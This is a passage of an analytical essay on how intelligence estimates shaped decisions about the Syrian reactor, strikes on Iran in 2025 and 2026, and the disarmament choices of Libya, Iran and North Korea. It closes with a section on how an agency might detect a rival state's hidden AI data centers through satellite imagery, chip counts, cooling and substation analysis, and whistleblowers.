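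In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the Americans dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to those in their satellite pictures. The photographs showed a reactor vessel like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium. The Syrians had added a false roof and thin outer walls that hid the resemblance.

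The Iraq failure shaped what happened next. "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure," President Bush told his intelligence chiefs, according to Zenko, in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*. They gave the material to two groups who had not worked on it:

- A private analyst with a security clearance looked for evidence that the building was a reactor, without being told where it stood. Within a few days he answered that it was a North Korean reactor.
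- Analysts from WINPAC, the CIA center that had defended Curveball, had to prove that it was something else. They considered a chemical weapons site, a missile plant and a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad. Their best alternative was a fake reactor, built to be bombed.

Nobody had given analysts a comparable task for the aluminum tubes, where the alternative explanation was that they were parts for ordinary rockets. In this case, the strongest alternative was so strange that it made the original conclusion more convincing.

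Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's account of what Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told Bush. Hayden had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for ten years. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. The agencies had found no plant to make the reactor's fuel and none to reprocess the used fuel to extract plutonium for a bomb.

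The officials who briefed reporters in 2008 insisted that they believed Syria's reactor was for weapons, because it was unsuited to research and had no power lines. They called their confidence low because they had little direct evidence of the rest of a weapons program, not because they doubted the reactor's purpose. Bush took the low confidence as a reason not to attack. He told Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, that he could not justify bombing a sovereign country unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program".

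By Woodward's account, Hayden later told others that he had kept to the facts but arranged his presentation to discourage a strike, because the intelligence was weak. His judgments were accurate, but he chose what to emphasize with a policy in mind, as officials had done in 2002 to support invading Iraq.

Jeffrey Lewis, the analyst who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, doubts that the apparent lack of plants should have reassured anyone, because the agencies might have failed to find them. A 1978 American government report had discussed how a state might build a reprocessing plant quickly and in secret. His objection is sound, because a search would probably have missed a small hidden plant.

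Bush also had reasons not to strike that did not depend on the estimate. He wrote in his memoir that bombing a country without warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback", according to Trade Arabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'*. The CIA told him that sabotage was unlikely to work. He preferred to expose the reactor publicly and press Syria to dismantle it under inspection. Vice President Cheney was the only one of Bush's advisers who argued for a strike.

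Olmert had the same photographs but judged the risk differently. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's mission to destroy Syria's nuclear reactor* reports that he suggested a weapons team might be hidden inside Syria's military research center, and thought the program mattered even if nobody could confirm that the team existed. The American briefers said Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence. The reactor seemed to be only weeks or months from operating. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before the Syrians loaded any fuel.

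The Washington Times (2008) reported that Assad denied the building was a reactor and asked why anyone would leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. Iraq had left its nuclear site at Tarmiya without them before 1991. Syria demolished the ruins that October, buried them and put up a new building on top. IAEA inspectors who visited in June 2008 found particles of processed uranium. Syria attributed the particles to Israeli munitions, which the IAEA thought improbable. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

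The agencies were right about the reactor, and probably about its purpose, although nobody has publicly shown that a weapons team existed. In September 2025 the IAEA reported finding processed uranium at another Syrian site that it suspected was connected to Al Kibar. This finding somewhat supports Lewis's suspicion that the agencies had missed parts of the program.

### Iran before the strikes of June 2025

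American agencies kept their main judgment about Iran for the next 18 years. On 25 March 2025 their director, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also warned that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at its highest level and was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Iranians had begun to talk publicly about building a bomb, which she thought was probably emboldening those who wanted one (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*).

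On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Iran's main nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. President Donald Trump said he wanted to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Talking Points Memo recalled the following year that he had dismissed Gabbard's testimony by saying "she's wrong."

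Trump's stated objective was easier to reconcile with the testimony than his remark was. The IAEA had been inspecting Iran's enrichment plants, so nobody disputed that they existed. Iran held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. A government could accept that Iran had not decided to build a bomb and still want to destroy its means of making one quickly. But Netanyahu's claim about weapons work went beyond the American judgment. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said that month that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

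After the strikes on Iran, the DIA judged with low confidence in a preliminary report that the program had been set back by only a few months. Officials who believed the program had been destroyed cited the low confidence as a reason to disregard the report. Bush had reacted to Hayden's fourth judgment in much the same way. The label was an honest sign that the evidence was thin, but it also made an unwelcome judgment easier to reject.

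### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that killed Khamenei. Trump cited an "imminent threat". According to Time (2026), Grossi said on 3 March that the IAEA had "no evidence" that Iran was building a nuclear weapon, and Trump told congressional leaders the next day that Iran would have had one within two weeks.

Gabbard's office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gave Congress several descriptions of Iran's nuclear activity before the war. The first row comes from its annual threat assessment (ODNI, 2026). Newsmax's *Tulsi Gabbard Pressed on Iran at Threats Hearing* (2026) compares the written and spoken Senate statements.

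| Statement | What Iran was doing before 28 February |
|---|---|
| Annual threat assessment | "Intending to try to recover" from the damage of June 2025 |
| Written statement to the Senate | "No efforts" to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium |
| Spoken statement to the Senate, 18 March | "Trying to recover from the severe damage" |
| Spoken statement to the House, 19 March | "Trying to recover", and it "maintained the intention to rebuild" enrichment |

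The descriptions can all be true if Iran wanted to rebuild and was making repairs, but not to its enrichment plants. But someone who heard only the Senate speech would have thought that Iran was already rebuilding. Senator Mark Warner accused Gabbard of omitting what contradicted the president. She said she had been short of time, and confirmed the written judgment when senators questioned her. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) restores the sentence about Iran's intentions but not the one stating that Iran had made no effort to rebuild.

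She also declined to say whether the agencies considered the threat imminent, saying that was for the president to decide. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, did call the threat "immediate", according to Jewish Insider's *Iranian regime is 'intact but largely degraded' amid strikes* (2026). But he based this partly on Iran's growing missile force, and said that since June 2025 Iran had been neither willing nor able to enrich uranium to 60 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Iran being two weeks from a bomb. Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had resigned the day before the hearing, saying that Iran posed no imminent threat.

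The administration had other reasons to attack. Ratcliffe told senators that Iran had never intended to follow through on its talks with Trump's envoys, according to NDTV's *'Iran Wasn't Restarting Nuclear Program': US Intel Chief Contradicts Trump*. JNS reported that Trump said earlier presidents should have attacked long before. These arguments are about Iran's government and its intentions. They would hold equally well if Iran were not close to a bomb, so an estimate of enrichment could not have refuted them.

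In May 2026, after a truce on 7 April, Reuters reported that the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the summer of 2025 (Slattery, Landay and Banco, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, 2026). According to the article's summary, this was because the new attacks had mostly hit conventional forces. JNS puts the estimate at nine to twelve months.

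The post-2004 rules are much harder to see in this testimony than in the 2007 estimates. Gabbard did not state her confidence in her judgments about Iran's nuclear program in either year or discuss sources, although the agencies may have done both in classified papers. Officials have since complained that intelligence sharing within the government is breaking down, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*. Even so, the agencies did not support the president's case for war as most of them had in 2002, when they told Bush that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. In 2026 they wrote that Iran was not rebuilding its enrichment plants, and the president went to war claiming that it was.

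### Wrong estimates, right estimates and disregarded ones

Better analysis could have helped most in Sudan, where a few more soil samples might have prevented the strike on the factory. In Syria, Israel attacked on the basis of a correct estimate, but the United States accepted the same estimate and decided not to attack. The two governments disagreed about how much danger to tolerate and what a strike might provoke, and more information about the building would not have settled that disagreement.

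The June 2025 American strikes are harder to classify. They were consistent with the agencies' judgment that Iran had an unprecedented stock of uranium, but Trump's claim that Iran was close to a bomb was at odds with their judgment that it was not building one. The February 2026 attack is the clearest case of a president acting despite an estimate, at least for his nuclear argument. More accurate analysis would not have restrained him, because he already had an estimate that contradicted him. He had also received warnings that the war could bring heavy casualties and attacks across the region, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*.

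A president who disregards an estimate may still be right about the facts, and the judgment of March 2026 was less secure than the one a year earlier. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured its uranium. After the strikes, Iran refused them access to key sites, so inspectors could no longer confirm where the 60 percent uranium was, and intelligence agencies had to judge largely from outside whether Iran was rebuilding. Setting the program back much further may require destroying or removing that uranium, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*.

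## What other governments learned from the invasion

A government with a secret weapons program could draw two opposite lessons from the invasion of Iraq. One was to give up the program to avoid an American attack, and the other was to finish the weapon to deter one. President Bush cited Libya as proof of the first lesson, and North Korea's government has said since 2003 that it drew the second.

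Leaders' statements about Iraq are weak evidence of their motives, because citing the invasion served their interests. Bush wanted to show that the war had achieved something, and North Korea wanted to justify its bomb. The timing of a policy change is better evidence. If a leader changed course before March 2003, the invasion cannot have caused the change, although the expectation of an invasion might have.

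The table shows the results of this test for three countries. All three belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and to accept IAEA inspections.

| | Early signs of the weapons effort | Change of course | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Bought a uranium conversion plant in the 1980s | Offered to disarm in May 1999, agreed in December 2003 | National interest and an end to isolation |
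| Iran | Mid to late 1980s | Cut back its weapons work in autumn 2003 | None, because Iran denies that it ever had a weapons program |
| North Korea | Inspectors found signs of secret plutonium work in 1992 | Announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, tested a bomb in October 2006 | American hostility, with Iraq as an example from spring 2003 |

### Libya

On 19 December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs and his longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors verify this. American troops had captured Saddam six days earlier. Vice President Cheney called Libya's decision one of the "great by-products" of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

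Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* traces Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs to secret talks that began in May 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says that Libya offered to do so at the first round. The Clinton administration did not pursue the offer because its intelligence showed no imminent threat, and because the families of people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, wanted Libya to settle that case first. The talks stopped in 2000 because officials feared a leak during the presidential campaign.

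Qaddafi kept buying nuclear equipment while he negotiated:

- September 2000: Libya receives two advanced centrifuges. It also orders 10,000 more.
- Late 2001 or early 2002: A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology, supplies a bomb design.
- August 2002: Qaddafi gives a visiting British minister positive assurances about his weapons. Blair then writes to him, reportedly with Bush's agreement, that a deal would bring normal relations with Washington.
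- March 2003: As American troops prepare to invade Iraq, the Libyans are ready "to deal for real", in a British diplomat's words.
- August 2003: Libya agrees to pay the Lockerbie families $2.7 billion.
- October 2003: The United States and its allies stop a ship, the *BBC China*, that is carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American and British experts enter Libyan weapons sites soon afterward.

If Indyk's account is right, fear of the Iraq war cannot explain why Libya first offered to disarm. It could explain why Qaddafi accepted a deal in 2003, because the purchases after 1999 suggest he was still undecided. The centrifuge parts, however, were still on their way six months after Baghdad fell. Libya had probably ordered them earlier, but if the invasion had frightened Qaddafi into disarming, he would have had good reason to cancel the order.

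The interception showed the Libyans how much Western intelligence knew. Until then they had talked only in general terms about letting experts in. The WMD Commission called the seizure a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its programs to scrutiny.

Jentleson and Whytock accept that American force played a part in Libya's disarmament, but think it was probably not the most important factor. Libya's oil industry depended on American equipment, and American sanctions continued after the UN's had ended. In 1998 Qaddafi sided with officials who wanted foreign investment, and in 1999 the head of the national oil company described searching junkyards for parts. The war might even have made Qaddafi feel safer, because it tied down the American army and aroused international opposition. Earlier attacks had not made him more cooperative either. Jentleson and Whytock think the American bombing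 of Libya in 1986 may have helped provoke the Lockerbie bombing.

They also point out that the Libyans repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States wanted to change their policies, not their government. A threat of invasion gives a leader reason to disarm only if he believes disarming will remove the threat. The invasion of Iraq made the threat more believable, but because Bush's aim there was to remove the ruler, the invasion can only have made assurances to other rulers less believable.

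Sanctions and diplomacy therefore explain more of Libya's decision, including the early offer and the terms Qaddafi wanted. The war and the interception may well have hastened the agreement. Without them, Qaddafi could have kept talking and buying for several more years.

### Iran

Iran had a more direct interest in Iraq's weapons than Libya did. Time dates the revival of Iran's nuclear effort to 1984, after Iranian intelligence reported that Iraq was working toward a bomb. In a 2007 estimate, American intelligence agencies traced Iran's weapons work back to at least the late 1980s and dated its halt to the autumn of 2003.

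US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program mainly because of "international scrutiny and pressure" after its secret nuclear work was exposed. An Iranian opposition group had revealed two undeclared sites in August 2002, and in September 2003 the IAEA gave Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, quotes Henry Kissinger's rival explanation, that Iran had seen American armies occupy Afghanistan and then overthrow Saddam. Kissinger dated the halt to February 2003, several months earlier than the agencies did, but his argument works at least as well for a halt in the autumn.

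Alternatively, Iran may no longer have needed a bomb to deter Iraq. Arms Control Today argues that Saddam's removal took away much of Iran's original motive. According to Outlook India, Saddam had especially wanted Iran's clerics to believe he had hidden weapons, and his overthrow in April was not enough to reassure them. If so, they may not have felt reassured until American searchers found nothing.

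Iranian documents that Israel seized and partly published give some idea of what officials were worried about. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, describes eight meetings in August and September 2003 at which officials divided up the warhead project. Work with a plausible civilian explanation could go to universities, and the rest would stay secret. One official wanted to hide neutron research because "we have no explanation" for it. They also separated work that would leave radioactive traces from work that would not.

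The officials' concern with traces and explanations supports the agencies' view that exposure mattered. Inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran that year, and the officials were planning how to avoid being caught again. Kissinger's view could still be right, because the fall of Baghdad gave the officials more reason to fear what might happen if inspectors did catch them. Albright and his coauthors also list fear of American strikes among the reasons for the reorganization. The documents are harder to reconcile with the idea that Iran had lost its motive, since officials who no longer wanted a bomb would not have needed to preserve the expertise.

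Albright and colleagues conclude that Iran never fully halted its weapons program and that the 2007 estimate was wrong. Much of their evidence comes from the Israeli government, which wanted to show that Iran could not be trusted, and they had only an Israeli translation of some of the minutes. Plans from 2003 also cannot show how much work Iran did later. The IAEA found that some activities continued after the coordinated program ended, which supports part of their case. The two sides agree that Iran broke up its organized warhead program in 2003, but disagree over whether the remaining research still counted as a weapons program.

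Iran's fear of invasion should have faded as the American army became stuck in Iraq. Iran resumed its enrichment work in January 2006. In February, after the IAEA's board voted to report it to the Security Council, Iran stopped observing the stricter inspection rules it had accepted in 2003. But the agencies judged that it had not restarted its weapons work by mid-2007, when the Americans were in serious trouble next door. Iran seems to have become bolder about enrichment, which it could defend as civilian, while remaining cautious about work it could not explain.

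### North Korea

North Korea's nuclear program began long before the war. The country joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found evidence that it had secretly separated plutonium. It then refused them access to suspicious sites and announced that it was leaving the treaty. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) reports that the United States drew up plans in June 1994 to bomb North Korea's reactor complex, but that South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, pleaded with President Clinton not to.

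North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but announced it again in January 2003, ten weeks before the invasion. The withdrawal took effect on 10 April, the day after Baghdad fell. No state had left the treaty before (du Preez and Potter, 2003, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*). Bush's threats might have caused the announcement, even though it came before the invasion. He had called North Korea, Iraq and Iran an "axis of evil" a year earlier, and by January he was obviously preparing for war with Iraq.

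Once the war began, North Korea used it to explain its refusal to disarm:

- 29 March 2003: A newspaper commentary, in KCNA's *All countries called upon to be cautious against U.S. assertions* (2003), accuses Washington of demanding inspections in order to disarm the country and then crush it. KCNA is the state news agency.
- Early April: The foreign ministry says the war shows that disarming through inspection "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it", according to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Week in Review 11 April 2003* (2003). It adds that even a non-aggression treaty would not prevent an attack. The Mail & Guardian points out that such a treaty had been its main demand.
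- Late April: American officials say that North Korea has told them it already has nuclear weapons, as Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 30 April, 2003* (2003) records.
- June: It says it has no intention of building a nuclear deterrent "without any reason" and offers to settle American concerns if Washington drops its hostile policy. The statement appears in KCNA's *DPRK 'Nuclear Deterrent Force' To Be Built If US Maintains 'Hostile Policy'*.

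Taken literally, these statements contradict one another. If North Korea already had a bomb in April 2003, it had not built it in response to a war that was five weeks old. If it was bluffing, its other statements about weapons deserve less trust too. The June offer suggests it was partly bargaining. Arms Control Today noted that North Korea had often made similar complaints about American threats before it could cite Iraq as a new example.

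North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The invasion of Iraq may have made its leaders more determined to do so, or persuaded them to reject a deal they would otherwise have accepted, but their public statements cannot establish either. Joel Wit, a former State Department official, thinks Kim Jong Un, who took power in 2011, saw nuclear weapons as a fallback in case he could not reach an agreement with Washington (Kuhn, 2026, *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate*).

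In March 2011 Western aircraft began bombing Libya to support a rebellion against Qaddafi. Within days North Korea's foreign ministry said the Americans had coaxed Libya into disarming so that they could attack it. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October. According to NDTV's *Why US Strikes On Iran Will Harden North Korea's Nuclear Resolve*, North Korean state media have since argued that the country needs nuclear weapons to avoid the fate of Saddam and Qaddafi.

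North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon five years before Qaddafi fell, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built them, but it was a good reason to keep them. Qaddafi had asked for assurances that disarming would protect his government, and eight years later some of the countries he had asked helped overthrow it. They intervened because he attacked a rebellion, not because of his old weapons programs. But another ruler might doubt that they would have intervened if Qaddafi could have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. It is far from certain that he would have had one by then, even if he had kept his program, because the intelligence agencies later decided that they had overestimated it.

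### After the attacks on Iran

In March 2026, the month after the United States and Israel attacked Iran for the second time in a year, Kim told North Korea's parliament that events proved "how just" its decision to keep nuclear weapons had been. *Has Iran Learned the North Korea Lesson* (2026) quotes the speech. The parliament also added to the constitution a rule, already in a 2022 law, that North Korea will retaliate automatically with nuclear weapons if an enemy kills its leaders. In June Kim called for a larger arsenal, according to Walla's *הלקח של קים מאיראן* (2026).

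Days before the February attack on Iran, Kim had already told a party congress that he would expand the arsenal. Lee notes in *Kim Jong-un’s nuclear calculus and silent victims* that he also left room for talks if Washington accepted North Korea as a nuclear state. The war gave him a better argument for a policy he already had. In *이란 공격 지켜본 김정은, 무슨 생각 하고 있을까?* (설, 2026), Korea University professor Lim Jae-cheon expects the attack to speed up the program at most. The historian Andrei Lankov goes further in Digi24's *Coreea de Nord urmărește și ia notițe*, saying the attack ended any remaining hope that North Korea will disarm.

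Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear program of Iran*. By April 2026 its government had indicated that it might leave the NPT. These steps would make it easier to build a bomb in secret, but they are not evidence that Iran has decided to build one. It could be using the threat of withdrawal to bargain.

The Iran war is some evidence against the claim that only nuclear weapons can save a government. Bennett (2026) points out in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that Iran's governmental structure survived, even though American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and the attackers killed many of its leaders. That may not reassure Kim Jong Un, who presumably also cares about his own survival.

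North Korea also escaped attack in 1994 without a reliable nuclear arsenal, but it had enough artillery within range of Seoul to cause enormous damage. Park and Kidron attribute North Korea's success in getting the bomb to South Korea's refusal to risk war, and say that Israel stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran because it accepted that risk. Their explanation works better for Syria than for Iraq, whose officials said they had turned to secret enrichment because Israel bombed their reactor.

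### Whether openness protects a state

Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons before the United States invaded, but it had destroyed most of them in secret and could not prove it. A government could conclude from this that disarming is useless, or just as reasonably that it should disarm openly and keep good records. The last months before the invasion fit the first conclusion better. Iraq was letting inspectors in and destroying missiles, and the inspectors were finding no weapons programs, but the United States still invaded.

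Iran is a more recent reason for doubt. IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared enrichment plants when Israel attacked in June 2025. In February 2026, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating between Iran and the United States, said that Iran was willing to give up its stock of enriched uranium and that he was confident it would let inspectors in, possibly including Americans. The second attack came within days. Iran may have offered less than he suggested. According to The Indian Express' *Iran nuclear talks were progressing*, Iranian state media said the country's negotiators had refused to send the uranium abroad or stop enrichment.

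A war can frighten a leader and still make him less willing to disarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he sees a 30 percent chance of an attack if he keeps his weapons program and a 5 percent chance if he gives it up openly. Disarming would lower the risk by 25 percentage points. After watching the invasion of another country, he raises his estimates to 50 and 40 percent. Keeping the program now looks more dangerous, but disarming would lower the risk by only 10 points. If a finished bomb would reduce the risk to 5 percent, he also has more reason to build one quickly.

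The invasion could also persuade a ruler to give up a weapons program if he thinks Iraq's mistake was secrecy. He might then put the risk of attack at 50 percent with the program and only 5 percent without it, so disarming would lower the risk by 45 percentage points. Assurances and inspections matter because they affect his estimate of the risk after disarming. Libya sought such assurances in 2003, and North Korea said that spring that it would no longer believe them.

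### What three cases can support

Libya disarmed, Iran cut back and North Korea went ahead, and each had other reasons that arose at about the same time. Three countries are too few to show whether the invasion made governments on average more or less likely to seek weapons. Even if all three had moved in the same direction, it could have been chance, since three coin tosses all match one time in four.

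The invasion did not start the nuclear programs in Libya, North Korea or Iran, and it did not prompt Libya's first offer or North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. It probably helped persuade Iran to hide or stop its riskiest work, although the exposure of Iran's secret sites explains that at least as well.

Jentleson and Whytock repeat the political scientist Alexander George's warning that anyone applying a lesson from one country to another must allow for the differences between them. They also cite case studies in which coercive diplomacy, the use of threats and limited force to change a government's policy, succeeded only 32 percent of the time, so Libya was already an unusual success before anyone tried to repeat it.

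The three countries are also the ones whose programs became public. A government that considered building a bomb after 2003 but dropped the idea for fear of invasion would have had no reason to say so, and one that started a program out of the same fear would have tried to hide it.

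## Judging whether a rival has a hidden AI data center

Since 2025, writers on AI strategy have discussed whether a state should sabotage or attack a rival's AI project before it gives the rival a decisive advantage. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that such deterrence depends on locating the rival's compute, the chips and data centers that AI runs on. Compute is covert if a state hides its existence, ownership or purpose.

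An intelligence agency would have to judge whether a site exists, whether it is for AI, and whether it is doing the work that the agency's government fears. In Iraq, the agencies were right that the depot at Al Musayyib and the aluminum tubes existed, but wrong about what the depot held and what the tubes were for.

### Finding the site

A large AI data center needs thousands of specialized chips, electricity to run them, cooling equipment, and staff. Researchers use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit for comparing data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW of power, while Teague and colleagues put the figure nearer 150 MW.

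The leading data centers had about 100,000 H100 chips in mid-2024, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks such sites from public sources. By late 2026, the largest site Epoch AI listed was the Anthropic-Amazon complex in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, drew 946 MW and had the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would have only about 9 percent of that capacity. To match the leaders, a rival would need a site that uses as much electricity as a million American homes.

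Construction on this scale is hard to miss. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes Al Jazeera's analysis of satellite images of a site in Ulanqab, in China's Inner Mongolia. The site was farmland and a small village in July 2025. About 15 months later, the first phase of an AI campus was running there at about 200 MW. People also talk about such projects before they are finished. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about 1,000 MW. People familiar with the project had told Bloomberg about it more than a year before it could open.

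Experts disagree about how well satellites can find undisclosed sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to identify without knowing where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, rates sites with the capacity of 10,000 H100s as still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, but says the problem becomes intractable as sites get smaller. The Federation assessed commercially available images, and both its case studies were of sites it already knew about. An agency with its own satellites, and with informants and power records to tell it where to look, should do better.

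Public lists of data centers have large gaps, so unlisted sites are common. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the remaining capacity is presumably not secret, because Epoch concentrates on the largest and newest sites.

As in Iraq, a failed search is weaker evidence when the target is small. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a rival has a hidden data center. If the search would find a site of several hundred megawatts nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If the suspected site is small enough that the search would find it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47 percent.

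### Counting chips and listening to people

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and then check that they stay where their owners say they are.

Without the rival's cooperation, the count is much rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad, and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. A companion ChinaTalk article reached almost the same number from how much computing Chinese AI services need. The match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the second estimate assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. Its author's range for that share, 10 to 30 percent, would give anything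 from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. The first estimate's author was confident only that his figure was within an order of magnitude. Even a 10 percent error would be 280,000 H100s, nearly three times the hidden site described above.

Chip counts are more useful for setting an upper limit. AI chips need a special kind of memory that is in short supply in China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A hidden project that relied on Huawei's chips could not be larger than the memory supply allowed.

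Human sources might reveal what a chip count misses. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing banned AI research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, and most of these depend on people, through whistleblowing, interviews or sting operations. A large project involves many people who could talk. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and say that technicians have to fix many such faults by hand. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research itself, which would leave fewer people who know what a site is for.

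Scher proposes rewarding whistleblowers with money, or with asylum for themselves and their families. But rewards also attract liars, as Curveball's case suggests, so an agency would have to confirm that an informant had worked where he claimed.

Most published verification schemes also assume that the rival has agreed to be checked. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

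- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that record measurements such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to these. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet or still need testing against a determined cheat. National intelligence is the only layer they describe as possibly feasible for one state acting alone, so a government judging a hostile rival would lack most of the system.

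### Recognizing an AI data center from outside

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power it can use. An Epoch researcher called cooling "a very useful clue" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch's method has five main steps:

1. Analysts find a possible site through news reports, company statements, permits or satellite images.
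2. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together, these distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.
3. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
4. They add up the cooling capacity and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. The result is the power available to the computers.
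5. They infer which chips the owner is likely to have from sales records, then divide the available power by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. In other cases, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference figure. Epoch warns that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, although it has not seen errors that large in practice.

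Epoch made a larger mistake when it took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin. It first calculated 1.5 GW, which its analysts realized was unrealistic for a building of that size. American analysts similarly misidentified the tanker trucks at Iraqi depots, but they had no simple physical check that would have exposed the mistake.

Substations provide another check. In Memphis, the local utility published the location and capacity of two substations near the first Colossus site. The Federation of American Scientists compared a third substation with one of them and inferred that it could supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. A closed country might not publish such data, but analysts could still measure its substations from above.

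Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of these methods because analysts cannot rely on American companies' permits and disclosures there. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch estimated that the site could support 286 MW based on its cooling equipment, 304 MW based on its substation, and 230 MW based on its backup generators. The rough agreement between estimates from three different kinds of equipment is evidence about the site's power, though it does not show which chips are inside.

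That matters because power is a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the working part of the site at 170 MW, with computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. With the chips used at Colossus 2, the same power would support the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. An analyst who measured the power correctly but assumed those chips would overestimate Huawei's capacity by a factor of more than two.

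Cooling also helps show whether a site is for AI. Horinger has three zones, and Epoch thinks only two have enough cooling for AI work. Some cooling systems are hard to see from above, although Epoch expects these designs to become less practical as chips need more power. A building's appearance is less reliable. Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou province, looks like a European town with a clock tower, according to The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*.

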